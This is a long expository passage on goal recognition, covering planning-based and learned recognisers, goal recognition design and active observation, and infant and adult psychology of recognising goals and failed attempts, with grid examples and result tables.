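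The program accounts for the observations by requiring each action to occur at least as often as the observer saw it. Its bounds can be too low because the counts needn't form a plan that an agent could carry out. If the constraints for the grid only balance arrivals and departures at each cell, the counts could combine a direct trip to B, which takes 4 moves, with a separate step from (2,0) to (3,0) and back, for a total of 6. A real trip to B that includes the observed move takes 10.

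The program also allows for missing observations. If m is the lowest bound for any goal and n is the number of observed actions, it calculates

**U = 1 + (m − n) / m**

and keeps each goal whose bound is no more than U × m. With a lowest bound of 10 and 2 observed actions, U is 1.8, so goals with bounds up to 18 stay on the list. With 10 observed actions, U is 1 and only the goals with the lowest bound remain. One version of the method instead favours the goals whose bounds rise least when the program adds the observations.

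Meneguzzi and colleagues prove that their basic method always keeps the true goal when the observer has seen the complete plan. If that plan has k actions, the true goal's lower bound on plan length is k. Every other goal's counts must include the same k actions, so no other goal's bound can be smaller. The proof assumes that the observed actions achieve the true goal, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the agent failed or gave up. Their tests showed higher accuracy and fewer selected goals on average than earlier methods.

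### Learning how agents pursue each goal

All of these methods need a description of what each action requires and does. Without one, a recogniser can learn from examples. Maynard and colleagues trained neural networks on observation sequences labelled with the true goal, then compared them with the cost-based method in navigation and in four standard sets of planning problems. The networks were more accurate and recognised goals earlier. But in navigation, three of the four networks were trained and tested on the same map with the same possible destinations, which gave them an advantage that an observer in a new place wouldn't have.

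Other recognisers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. For each candidate goal, GRAQL (2022) learns a table that estimates how useful each action is in each state. It then finds the goal whose table best matches the observed actions. Because it relies on tables, GRAQL only works in settings with a limited number of distinct states and actions.

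DRACO, the method in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, replaces the tables with neural networks, so it can also handle continuous movement. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and estimates how likely that policy was to produce the observed behaviour. The calculation no longer uses the cost of a plan, but it still assumes the agent is rational, since each policy represents what an agent would do after learning to pursue that goal well.

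*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) compares DRACO with a version that uses one policy for all goals and takes the goal as an input. The single policy saves training time and can accept new goals without retraining from scratch. The table shows how often each version identified the right goal from the first part of the agent's movements.

| Environment | Version | 30% observed | 50% | 70% | 100% |
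|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | One policy per goal | 90% | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| | One policy for all | 86% | 84% | 96% | 98% |
| Parking | One policy per goal | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| | One policy for all | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Maze with four rooms | One policy per goal | 56% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| | One policy for all | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Maze with an obstacle | One policy per goal | 57% | 81% | 92% | 87% |
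| | One policy for all | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |

Outside the robot arm problems, the single policy did no better when the observer saw more, which suggests it hadn't learned to behave differently for different goals. Another recogniser, GRAML, learns to judge whether two sequences lead to the same goal. The version of GRAML that compares the observations with example sequences for each goal improved from 75 to 96 per cent in the four-room maze. Shamir and colleagues note that learned recognisers generally need extensive training and are sensitive to changes in the environment.

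Their test may also overstate how well the recognisers work, because the software's trained agents both generate the observed behaviour and support the recognisers. A recogniser may do well partly because the agent it is watching learned in the same way as its own policies.

The most recent work, *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026), applies the idea to teams, inferring which agents are working together and each team's goal. Its blocks problems had 7,154,784 possible combinations of teams and goals at every step. Since a combination's score is the sum of its teams' scores, the program can discard groups of combinations that can't reach the top of the ranking. By the last step it constructed only 10 complete combinations, yet it produced the same top 10 as an exhaustive search and ran 2.43 to 2.91 times as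 fast overall.

Thomas and colleagues also lower a goal's score if its condition doesn't hold when the agents finish. This makes sense when agents usually succeed, because an unmet goal is then probably not the one they had. But if a team tried and failed, the penalty lowers the score of its actual goal. An observer can therefore use this kind of recogniser to detect failure only by also accounting for how often agents fail.

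### Test sets made by one planner

The accuracy of a recogniser also depends on where its test problems come from. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* points out that nearly all recent methods have used either Ramírez and Geffner's problems or a later set derived from them. The plans in both sets came from planners that use heuristic search, which relies on estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. These planners tend to produce certain kinds of plan, but a real agent might reach the same goal in another way.

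The 2026 work used a different planner to generate five plans for each goal in Ramírez and Geffner's set, then hid some actions in each plan. It tested one recogniser, Pereira and colleagues' landmark method. In a blocks problem with half the actions hidden, the recogniser identified the right goal for only one of the five plans.

The overall results depend on how many of the five plans the recogniser must get right for a goal to count as correct. The table shows the average share of selected goals that were correct under three such requirements.

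| Share of the plan observed | At least 1 of 5 right | At least 3 of 5 right | All 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

When the observer sees the whole plan, the agent's choice of plan makes little difference. With only a tenth of the plan, the recogniser rarely succeeds on all five. It then selects 1.47 goals on average, about the same as on the old problems, so the lower scores don't come from longer lists of guesses.

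The work also reports accuracy, the share of candidate goals that the recogniser correctly accepts or rejects. A recogniser can score highly on this measure without finding the right goal. With 20 candidates, one that selects a single wrong goal still scores 90 per cent, because it correctly rejects the other 18. On the old problems, the landmark method had an accuracy of 85 per cent with a tenth of the plan observed and 95 per cent with half. When it had to get all five plans right, these figures fell to 76 and 91 per cent.

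The work attributes the drop to planner bias, but the stricter requirement could explain much of it. A recogniser with an independent 80 per cent chance of success on each plan would get all five right only about 33 per cent of the time, whichever planner made them. When the landmark method had to get only three of the five plans right, its accuracy was 82 per cent with a tenth of the plan observed and 97 per cent with half, which is close to the old results. The new problems show that success on one plan for a goal poorly predicts success on another when most of the actions are missing. To measure the bias itself, researchers would need to compare scores on single plans from different planners and test more than one recogniser.

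### From recognition back to planning

Ramírez and Geffner used planners to recognise goals. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, using goal recognition to guide a planner's search. A planner usually has to choose which of many unfinished plans to extend next. Rosa and colleagues treat each unfinished plan as the observed actions of an imaginary agent and estimate how strongly those actions suggest that the agent is pursuing the goal. The planner then extends the most promising plan.

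In the basic model, the planner has a sample of complete paths from the starting state, some of which reach the goal. Each path has a weight. The probability that an unfinished plan will reach the goal is the total weight of the successful paths that begin with it, divided by the total weight of all the paths that begin with it. For example, if 10 equally weighted paths begin with a step to the right and 6 of them reach the goal, the probability of reaching the goal after that step is 0.6.

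A planner can always extend the unfinished plan with the highest probability, choosing the longer one in a tie. Rosa and colleagues prove that if the sample contains at least one successful path, this planner finds a solution after extending at most as many plans as the length of the longest successful path in the sample. The planner can instead rank unfinished plans by their likelihood, which is the share of the successful paths' total weight that belongs to paths beginning with that plan. If lower-cost paths have more weight, the first solution it finds is the lowest-cost one in the sample, though it may have to explore more to find it.

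These results describe an ideal case, since a planner that already had a successful path wouldn't need to search for one. Rosa and colleagues therefore derive two heuristics that are quick to calculate, and report that both improve on leading planners in standard tests.

Their probability also differs in meaning from Ramírez and Geffner's posterior. In the basic model, a path counts as directed at the goal only if it ends there, so the 0.6 in the example is the chance of reaching the goal. The model cannot represent an agent that wants the goal but fails to reach it.

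## How do people work out goals, including goals that were missed?

Unlike Ramírez and Geffner's formula, people recognise goals without calculating the costs of plans, and they start in infancy. At 6 months, infants expect a person to keep reaching for the same object, and by 10 months they can recognise what someone was reaching for even if the hand never gets there. The standard formulation of goal recognition leaves out such failed attempts.

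### Reaches and detours

Infants can't say what they think someone is trying to do, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In a habituation experiment, infants watch the same event until they lose interest. The experimenter then shows changed versions, and infants usually look longer at the ones they find new or unexpected.

Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998 with infants of 6 and 9 months. As Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) describe in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, the infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects on a table. Woodward then swapped the objects, and the hand reached either for the same object in its new place or for the other object, which was now in the old place. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other object, although the arm followed the familiar path. They seem to have recognised the goal, but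 the experiment provides no evidence about failure because every reach succeeded.

Infants also seem to need some consistency before they attribute a goal. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) describes work in which Duh and Wang showed 14-month-olds a person who acted on one object and later switched to another. The infants still attributed a goal to this person only if the first three actions were all on the same object.

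*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether 12-month-olds expect agents to move efficiently. In experiments of this kind, an agent jumps over a barrier to reach a target. The experimenter then removes the barrier, and the agent either makes the same jump or goes straight to the target. According to a summary of this research in *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022), infants look longer at the jump, even though they have seen it many times and the straight path is new.

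A control condition helps to rule out that infants just find jumps more interesting. In this condition, Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) explain, the agent took the same detour, but the obstacle stood behind the agent, out of the way. These infants looked about equally at the two later events, presumably because the detour had never made sense. Baillargeon and colleagues add that many laboratories have replicated the findings. As in Woodward's experiment, the agent always reached its goal, so the evidence concerns only whether infants recognize the goal.

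Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues explain such results by proposing that infants take a "teleological stance". The infant relates an action to its outcome and the physical obstacles in the way, and expects the action to reach that outcome efficiently. This doesn't require any idea of what the agent thinks or wants. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) distinguishes teleological from mentalistic explanations with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" is teleological, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. The paper argues that children develop the second kind of explanation by extending the first.

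An infant can find the goal of a successful action by looking at its result, but to find the goal of a failed action, the infant has to work out an outcome that never happened.

### Actions that fail

*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Brandone and Wellman, 2009) compared infants' understanding of successful and failed reaches. Infants of 10 and 12 months recognised that both kinds were directed at a goal, whereas 8-month-olds recognised this only for successful reaches. The older infants may not have registered that the failed reaches had failed, though, because an infant could work out where the hand was heading without noticing that it came back empty.

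An experiment by Behne and colleagues (2005) gives better evidence that infants notice failure. An adult handed toys across a table to infants, but sometimes kept a toy back or tried to hand it over and couldn't. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* (Broekhof, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 9-month-olds were more impatient with an adult who was unwilling than with one who was unable. The infant ended up without the toy in both cases, so the outcome alone can't explain the difference. Unless the infants were just reacting to the adult's manner, they recognised both the goal of handing over the toy and the failure to achieve it.

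In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether children would complete an act they had only seen someone attempt. He made five unfamiliar toys and divided 40 children aged 18 months into four groups of 10. One group saw an adult complete an act with each toy, such as pulling a dumbbell apart or hanging a loop on a prong. A second group saw him try and fail three times at each act. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, for example, or he dropped the loop beside the prong. He showed no disappointment in his face or words. A third group saw him handle the toys without attempting the acts, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. The table shows the percentage of children who completed each act.

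| What the children saw | Pull dumbbell apart | Press button with stick | Hang loop on prong | Put beads in cylinder | Fit square over post | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 100% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Handling only | 40% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| No demonstration | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 24% |

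Children who saw only failures did as well as those who saw the completed acts. They took an average of 5.1 seconds to complete an act, not significantly longer than the other group's 4.0 seconds, so they probably didn't discover the acts by trial and error. Many children in both groups struggled with the square, which Meltzoff attributes to their limited dexterity.

Of the children who saw the adult only handle the toys, 9 out of 10 copied his arbitrary movements at least once, so children of this age will copy a movement that has no obvious purpose. But children who saw the failed attempts usually did what the adult had been trying to do. They treated his slips as something to correct, which suggests that they recognised both the goal and the failure.

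The adult's movements may instead have drawn attention to what the toys could do. Seeing a loop repeatedly fall beside a prong might make a child think of hanging it on the prong, whatever the adult wanted. Meltzoff tested part of this idea with 60 other children of the same age. Half saw a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart, and half saw a mechanical device make similar movements and slip off in the same way. Both groups watched for more than 98 per cent of the demonstration, but 60 per cent of the children who saw the person then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who saw the device.

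Similar movements alone were therefore not enough. But children may generally be less inclined to learn from machines, and Meltzoff had no group that saw the device succeed. This second experiment also used only the dumbbell, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation for the other four toys.

Completing a failed attempt may not require much understanding of other people's minds. Broekhof and colleagues gave a version of Meltzoff's task to 63 autistic children and 69 typically developing children, aged about four and a half on average. The two groups did equally well, although the autistic children had more difficulty understanding what other people wanted or believed.

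Infants find it harder to use a failed attempt to predict how someone else will react. In *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015) showed 32 infants of about 12 months a cartoon circle trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The circle later approached one of them. When the helper had succeeded, infants looked for an average of 26.7 seconds if the circle approached the hinderer and 11.0 seconds if it approached the helper. When the helper had tried but failed, the times (11.8 and 15.5 seconds) weren't reliably different. Another 16 infants, aged about 16 months, did expect the circle to prefer the failed helper.

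The evidence doesn't rule out that 12-month-olds can recognise a failed attempt to help. Only 16 infants saw the failed helper, and Lee and colleagues calculate that their test had a 9 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed. In a further experiment, 12-month-olds took the characters' intentions into account when the outcome was unclear. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Hamlin, who found that 8-month-olds themselves preferred a failed helper to a failed hinderer. Infants may recognise an attempt well before they can work out what it means to the recipient.

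By about 13 months, infants also seem sensitive to failures that could have happened but didn't. Liu and colleagues showed 32 infants an agent that jumped over trenches to reach two targets. It risked a deeper trench for one target than for the other, but the jumps were identical and always succeeded. When the agent could later choose freely between the targets, infants looked longer if it chose the one it had risked less for (24.6 seconds versus 21.5). They seem to have inferred that the agent preferred the target it had faced more danger to reach. Across four experiments, infants of 12 to 15 months (104 in total) showed sensitivity to danger, but 10-month-olds (102 in total) didn't consistently.

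### Simpler accounts of what infants do

Some researchers argue that infants understand a reach by simulating it with the parts of the brain that control their own movements. They point to mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. According to the direct matching hypothesis, observers understand an action because seeing it activates their own plan for that action.

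Robson and Kuhlmeier review evidence that infants' own experience matters for understanding other people's goals. In one experiment, 3-month-olds who could barely grasp wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. Afterwards, they expected an adult to keep reaching for the same object, as Woodward's older infants did. Infants without this experience did not, and in later work neither did infants who had only watched someone else use the mittens. In another study, 10-month-olds who had practised fetching a toy with a cane recognised the goal of an adult using a cane, but those who had only watched the training did not.

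There is also evidence from adults. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the brain area that controls the hand, people became worse at looking ahead to where a reaching hand was going. Disrupting the area that controls the leg did not have this effect.

But infants also attribute goals to cartoon shapes and to bodies making impossible movements, though they can't have experienced being either. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) reports that infants can infer the goals of reaches they can't yet perform. Another problem is that mirror neurons don't respond to a mimed grasp with no object. If an observer relied on these neurons to find an action's goal, the neurons would have to respond before the observer could tell that the mime had no goal.

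Robson and Kuhlmeier describe Southgate's compromise, in which infants first identify the goal from other cues and then use their motor system to predict how the agent will reach it. This account seems to fit failed actions better than direct matching does. An exact simulation of the movements in Meltzoff's study would end with the hand slipping off the dumbbell, and the observer would already need to know the goal to simulate the successful action instead.

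Other researchers think that infants learn associations between things they see together, without representing goals. In Woodward's experiment, an infant might associate the hand with a particular toy and look longer when the pairing changes. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* reports evidence against this explanation: infants didn't attribute a preference for the toy to the person when the other toy was absent. A reach reveals a preference only if the person could have chosen something else, but infants should have associated the hand with the toy either way.

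Robson and Kuhlmeier report that 5-month-olds have attributed goals in variations on Woodward's experiment, but that results for younger infants are mixed. This could mean that the ability is still developing, or that it is hard to measure in infants so young.

### Inverse planning

Adults can say how likely they think each goal is, so researchers can compare these judgements with a mathematical model's predictions. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people infer goals by reversing a mental model of how agents plan.

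*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to emotions and describes its two parts. A forward model predicts how an approximately rational agent would act, given what it wants and believes. Bayesian inversion then infers from the observed actions the goals and beliefs that probably caused them.

A simple forward model for the five-by-five grid gives each available action a probability in each cell:

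**P(a | s, G) = exp(−β × C(a)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a′))**

Here s is the agent's cell, a is an action, and C(a) is the lowest cost of reaching G if the agent takes a first. The sum covers every action a′ available in s. As before, β is how strongly the agent avoids unnecessary cost. To infer the goal, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions under each goal to get that goal's likelihood, then applies Bayes' rule.

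Suppose the agent can also wait, which costs 0 at its goal and 1 anywhere else. At the start, an agent going to A has a total cost of 4 if it moves right, 5 if it waits and 6 if it moves up. With β = 1, it moves right with probability 0.665. An agent going to B moves right with probability 0.090, and one going to C with probability 0.422. With equal priors, the posterior probability of A after the first move right is 0.665 / 1.178, or 0.565. The table continues the calculation as the agent walks along the bottom edge and stops in A.

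| What the observer has seen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move right | 0.565 | 0.076 | 0.359 |
| Two moves right | 0.701 | 0.008 | 0.291 |
| Four moves right, arriving in A | 0.849 | 0.000 | 0.151 |
| The same, then one turn waiting | 0.948 | 0.000 | 0.052 |
| The same, then three turns waiting | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

Ramírez and Geffner's formula gave A a probability of only 0.638 after the same four moves. The step-by-step model gives A a higher probability because an agent going to C would have had four chances to move up and taken none of them. The model can also use the agent's stop in A as evidence, so A's posterior, which is also the probability that the agent succeeded, rises from 0.849 on arrival to 0.995 after three turns. This assumes that the agent hasn't given up, since an agent that abandoned its trip to C while in A would look the same.

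Baker and colleagues tested their theory with animations of an agent moving through simple mazes with several marked goals. People rated how likely each goal was, and the researchers compared these ratings with the posteriors from different forward models. The agent kept the same goal throughout in one model, could change its goal along the way in another, and could have a subgoal to visit first in a third.

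The ratings closely followed the predictions of inverse planning, but the best-fitting version depended on the task. When people judged the agent's goal while the agent was still moving, the model that allowed the goal to change fitted better than the one with a fixed goal. This difference matters for judging success. If an agent heads for B, turns round and ends at A, an observer who assumes a fixed goal will treat the first part of the trip as an inefficient route to A, while one who allows for a change can infer that the agent wanted B and gave up on it. Later computer models also allow for mistakes in the agent's planning.

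Prior expectations can strongly affect adults' judgements. Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011), in *What Are They Up To?*, showed 30 adults videos of a hand action, cut off before it was complete, and asked whether the person meant to lift, rotate or move an object. In one session, the researchers made one intention more common than the others so that viewers would expect it. Another 30 adults watched sequences of three actions and judged which shape the person was building.

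Viewers combined what they saw with what they expected, but relied more on their expectations when judging the larger goal of a sequence or whether a player in a game meant to cooperate. This makes sense because the same movement can serve many larger goals. But relying on expectations may also make an observer slow to abandon a wrong guess about the goal.

In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky compared how much people's judgments about an agent's goal were influenced by its actions, their timing and whether each goal was achievable. Actions had the most influence. Timing came second, perhaps because a long pause can suggest that the agent is working on a difficult problem. Whether a goal was achievable mattered mainly when people hadn't seen any actions, and even then they may have been responding more generally to how complicated the solution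 was.

People may therefore be willing to attribute a goal that the agent cannot reach, which an observer must do to recognise a doomed attempt. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky found that Bayesian inference described people's judgements well, particularly when the model used an online planner, which plans while it acts instead of settling the whole plan in advance.

A model that closely fits human ratings shows how people judge goals, but not how often those judgments are right. Houlihan and colleagues make this distinction about their own work and note that people systematically misjudge others' emotions in some situations.

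### Emotion as evidence of the outcome

Observers who can't see whether an agent succeeded may still see how the agent reacts. To learn from a reaction, they need some idea of how success and failure make people feel. Houlihan and colleagues studied how people understand these emotions by asking them to predict what contestants would feel in the television game "Split or Steal".

In one example, two players compete for $100,000. If both choose to split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers expect a player to feel joy, relief and gratitude when both split, and disappointment, envy and contempt when the player splits but the other steals.

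The model makes such predictions in three stages. First, it uses inverse planning to infer a player's preferences and beliefs from their choice. Then it works out how the player would evaluate the result, including whether they wanted it, whether they expected it and how it compares with what could have happened. Finally, it converts these evaluations into predictions for 20 emotions.

Observers' predictions took into account how much players cared about fairness and their reputation, as well as money. A model that included only money couldn't account for these predictions. A player who wins everything by stealing might be delighted with the money but feel guilty about betraying the other player. An observer who saw only the guilt could wrongly conclude that the player had lost.

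Houlihan and colleagues predict emotions from outcomes, but an observer can also infer a person's desires and beliefs from their reaction, which psychologists call reverse appraisal. Houlihan and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who used inverse planning to model how people do this. A smile suggests that the person wanted the outcome, and wide eyes suggest that they didn't expect it.

If the observer knows the goal, the same reasoning gives a probability of success. Suppose a man is trying to open a door that the observer can't see, and the observer gives him a 0.5 chance of succeeding. Suppose also that he smiles 80 per cent of the time when he succeeds and 10 per cent when he fails. If he smiles, the probability that he opened the door rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. If he instead smiles after half of his failures to hide his disappointment, it rises only to about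 0.62.

When an observer can see the outcome but isn't sure of the goal, the agent's reaction is evidence about the goal. If a man tries a door, finds it locked and smiles, he may have wanted to make sure it was locked. If so, he achieved his goal, even though it looked like he was trying to get in and failed.

Infants may begin to connect emotions with outcomes before their first birthday. In *Preverbal infants identify emotional reactions that are incongruent with goal outcomes*, Skerry and Spelke (2014) tested 32 eight-month-olds and 32 ten-month-olds. The infants watched a cartoon character try to reach a mat, jumping over a barrier when there was one. The character either reached the mat or hit the barrier and rolled back, and then either smiled and giggled or frowned and cried.

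Infants looked at reactions that didn't match the outcome for an average of 13.8 seconds, compared with 11.7 seconds for those that did. The difference came mainly from infants looking longer when the character cried after succeeding. When it failed, they didn't look reliably longer at a smile than at a frown. Adults who rated the same animations found smiling after a failure strangest, rating it 5.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 for crying after a success.

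The experiment is evidence that infants recognise the goal and distinguish success from failure, because they paid attention to the same crying for longer after the character reached the mat. There is weaker evidence that they know how an agent should react to failure. They could also have learned from experience that crying rarely follows success, without understanding that the agent has feelings about its goal. *Hold on Tight! Linking Emotions and Actions in the Infant Brain* (2025) reported that infants seem to expect someone to keep exploring an object, especially if the person shows positive emotion.

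## Why do several goals fit the same actions, and when does more watching help?

An observer, whether a person or a program, often finds that several goals fit everything it has seen an agent do. No amount of data removes every ambiguity, but the observer can often narrow down the goal by waiting, looking from a better position, changing the setting or asking the agent.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

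Plans for different goals often begin with the same actions. *Plan Recognition Design* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a footballer who can defend by running and then blocking. The player can also attack by running and kicking in either order, or by blocking and then kicking. A player who starts by running could be doing either, and the next action shows which. A teammate may also need to know the plan, such as which side the attack will come from. Recognising the plan takes at least as long as recognising the goal, because anyone who knows the plan also knows the goal.

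Missing observations can leave a goal unclear even after the agent's actions have revealed it. Suppose the agent in the five-by-five grid moves right and then up. An observer who sees both moves and assumes the agent is efficient can tell that it is going to C. An observer who misses the second move can't tell whether the goal is A or C, and has to wait for more evidence or find a better view.

One goal can also be a step towards another. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a poison whose effects go unnoticed until it is too late for a cure. The same movements work the pump, refill the cistern and poison the people in the house. If someone keeps asking the man why he is doing this, each answer can give a larger goal. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article on *Intention*, explains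 that these answers run in the opposite order to the agent's reasoning, which starts with the end and works back to the means.

Watching the man for longer may not help, because a poisoner would have to come back day after day, but so would someone whose job was to keep the cistern full. The observer could learn more from a change in the setting. According to Anscombe, a man can't be pumping in order to poison the household if he accepts that pumping won't poison them, so the observer could tell him that the source is now clean. If he believes this and stops, he was probably pumping to poison them. If he believes it and carries on, he must have another reason to pump, though he may have had both reasons before.

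The same test can help identify side effects, which are results an agent causes without aiming at them. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* gives the example of someone who intentionally throws a baseball in the air but unintentionally breaks a window. An observer might think breaking the window was the goal, since the throw was an effective way to do it. If the thrower then moves away from the windows and keeps playing, the damage was probably an accident. Someone who wanted to break the window and missed would be more likely to stay and throw again.

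### When the ambiguity affects success

Uncertainty about the goal makes success uncertain only if the final state satisfies some of the possible goals but not others. Suppose the grid agent wants either to be in C or to be anywhere in the right-hand column, and the observer gives each goal a probability of 0.5. The agent has succeeded if it finishes in C and failed if it finishes at (2,2), whichever goal it had. But if it finishes in A, it has satisfied only the second goal, so the probability of success is 0.5.

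In Anscombe's example, a full cistern shows that the man has refilled it, but not whether he has poisoned anyone. To know whether he succeeded, an observer has to find out which he was trying to do, and may also have to wait for the poison to take effect.

An observer who infers the goal only from the final state will always conclude that the agent succeeded. Thompson describes another of Anscombe's examples, which illustrates this problem. A detective follows a shopper and lists what is in the shopper's basket. If the shopper's own list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes the basket, whereas the detective would correct a mismatch by changing the list. The detective's list will therefore match the basket even if the shopper forgot something.

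### Measuring how long a goal can stay unclear

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure how long a setting allows an agent's goal to remain unclear. They call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan for at least two goals. The worst-case distinctiveness of the setting, or wcd, is

**wcd = the length of the longest non-distinctive sequence**

Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is the largest number of steps an optimal agent can take before its goal must become clear, so a lower number is better for the observer. The definition assumes that actions have fixed outcomes and that the observer sees every action. Under these assumptions, at most one goal remains possible once the observer has seen more than wcd actions.

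In the grid, wcd is 4. The only optimal plan for A is to move right four times, and those moves also begin an optimal plan for C. Likewise, B's only optimal plan is to move up four times, which also begins an optimal plan for C. Keren and colleagues prove that wcd can't exceed the second-highest goal cost, which is also 4 here, so no layout with these goal costs could have a higher wcd.

An agent going to A therefore never makes a move that rules out C before it arrives. Only what it does next, such as stopping, can show which goal it had. An agent going to C usually reveals its goal much sooner. If it chooses at random among the 70 shortest routes, it turns off the edge after an average of 1.6 moves.

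One way to calculate wcd is to build sequences one action at a time. For each sequence, a planner checks which goals have an optimal plan that starts with those actions. The program discards the sequence if fewer than two goals remain, because no further action can make it ambiguous again. The wcd is the length of the longest sequence it keeps.

Keren and colleagues also developed a faster method, which models two agents with different goals. The agents start together and take the same actions until they separate. Each shared step slightly lowers the joint plan's score, so the plan with the lowest score keeps them together for as long as possible. The total reduction must be less than 1, the least a detour can add to the score, so that neither agent leaves its optimal route to share more steps.

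For A and C, the two trips cost 4 + 8 = 12 without a discount. A discount of 0.2 per shared step lowers the total to 11.4 if the trips share three steps and to 11.2 if they share four, so the planner chooses four. The program repeats this for every pair of goals and takes the largest result. In the grid, the results are 4 for A and C, 4 for B and C, and 0 for A and B, so the largest is 4.

### Changing the setting

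A designer can lower wcd by making some actions unavailable. Keren and colleagues require that this doesn't increase the minimum cost of reaching any goal. They first look for the lowest possible wcd, then for the smallest set of actions whose removal achieves it.

Suppose the designer blocks the moves from (4,0) to (4,1) and from (0,4) to (1,4). An agent going to C can no longer take a shortest route through A or B. It can still share its first three moves with an agent going to A, for example, but must then move up from (3,0) to (3,1). Blocking the two moves therefore lowers wcd from 4 to 3. The shortest routes to A and B still take 4 moves, and the shortest routes to C still take 8, because 68 of the original 70 remain.

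The change also helps the observer judge success. In the original grid, an optimal agent that has just reached A could be on its way to C. After the change, an optimal agent that reaches A must have wanted A, so its arrival shows that it succeeded. This only works if the agent is optimal, because a careless one that walked into A on its way to C would now look as if it had achieved its goal.

The designer can continue by blocking the exits from (3,0) and (0,3), then those from (2,0) and (0,2), in the same way.

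| Moves blocked | wcd | Shortest routes to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 68 |
| 4 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 1 | 40 |

A wcd of 0 is impossible here without lengthening the route to a goal. The agent's first move towards C has to be right or up, and each of those moves also starts the route to A or B.

In Keren and colleagues' airport example, passengers enter at one point and walk to either domestic or international flights. They can walk straight ahead for four steps before they have to turn left or right, so wcd is 4. A single barrier makes them turn at once, which lowers wcd to 0 without lengthening either route.

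To find such changes, their program tests larger and larger sets of actions to remove. It only needs to consider actions in the pair of plans that currently share the longest beginning, because removing any other action would leave that pair unchanged. It also stops expanding a set that raises the cost of reaching a goal, since removing more actions can't lower that cost again.

They tested the program on problems based on Ramírez and Geffner's, with a limit of 30 minutes for each.

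| Problems (number) | Search finished | wcd lowered | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (94) | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
| Moving keys in a grid (163) | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Delivering packages (220) | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Spelling words with blocks (233) | 63% | 9% | 1 |

When the program found an improvement, it often needed to remove very few actions. In one problem, blocking a single move lowered wcd from 4 to 0. But it found no improvement in more than half of the problems in every set. In the blocks problems, this could be partly because many searches ran out of time, but nearly all the navigation searches finished. Many settings seem to have little room for improvement because every goal must stay as easy to reach as before.

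Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Plan Recognition Design* lists extensions to agents that don't act optimally, actions with uncertain outcomes and actions the observer can't see. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) also lets the designer open blocked cells. This could help by giving a goal a shorter route of its own.

### Looking in the right place

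If the designer can't change the setting, the observer may still be able to choose where to look. Researchers call this active goal recognition. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a bathroom and fetch food while predicting which door a person will use, so that it can open that door. Watching the person takes time away from the robot's other tasks, so the paper's method includes penalties for observing and for predicting wrongly in the robot's planning problem.

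*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* considers an observer whose only task is to identify the goal. At each step, the observer assigns a probability to every combination of the agent's location and goal. It predicts how an agent with each goal would move, then updates the probabilities according to whether it sees the agent. Not seeing the agent is also evidence, because it lowers the probability of any goal that would have brought the agent into view.

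For example, suppose an observer of the original grid can place one sensor, which detects whether the agent enters a particular cell. The three goals start out equally likely, and the agent picks a shortest route at random. The table shows the probabilities of A, B and C after each possible sensor reading.

| Sensor's cell | Agent detected (A, B, C) | Agent not detected (A, B, C) | Expected confidence |
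|---|---|---|---|
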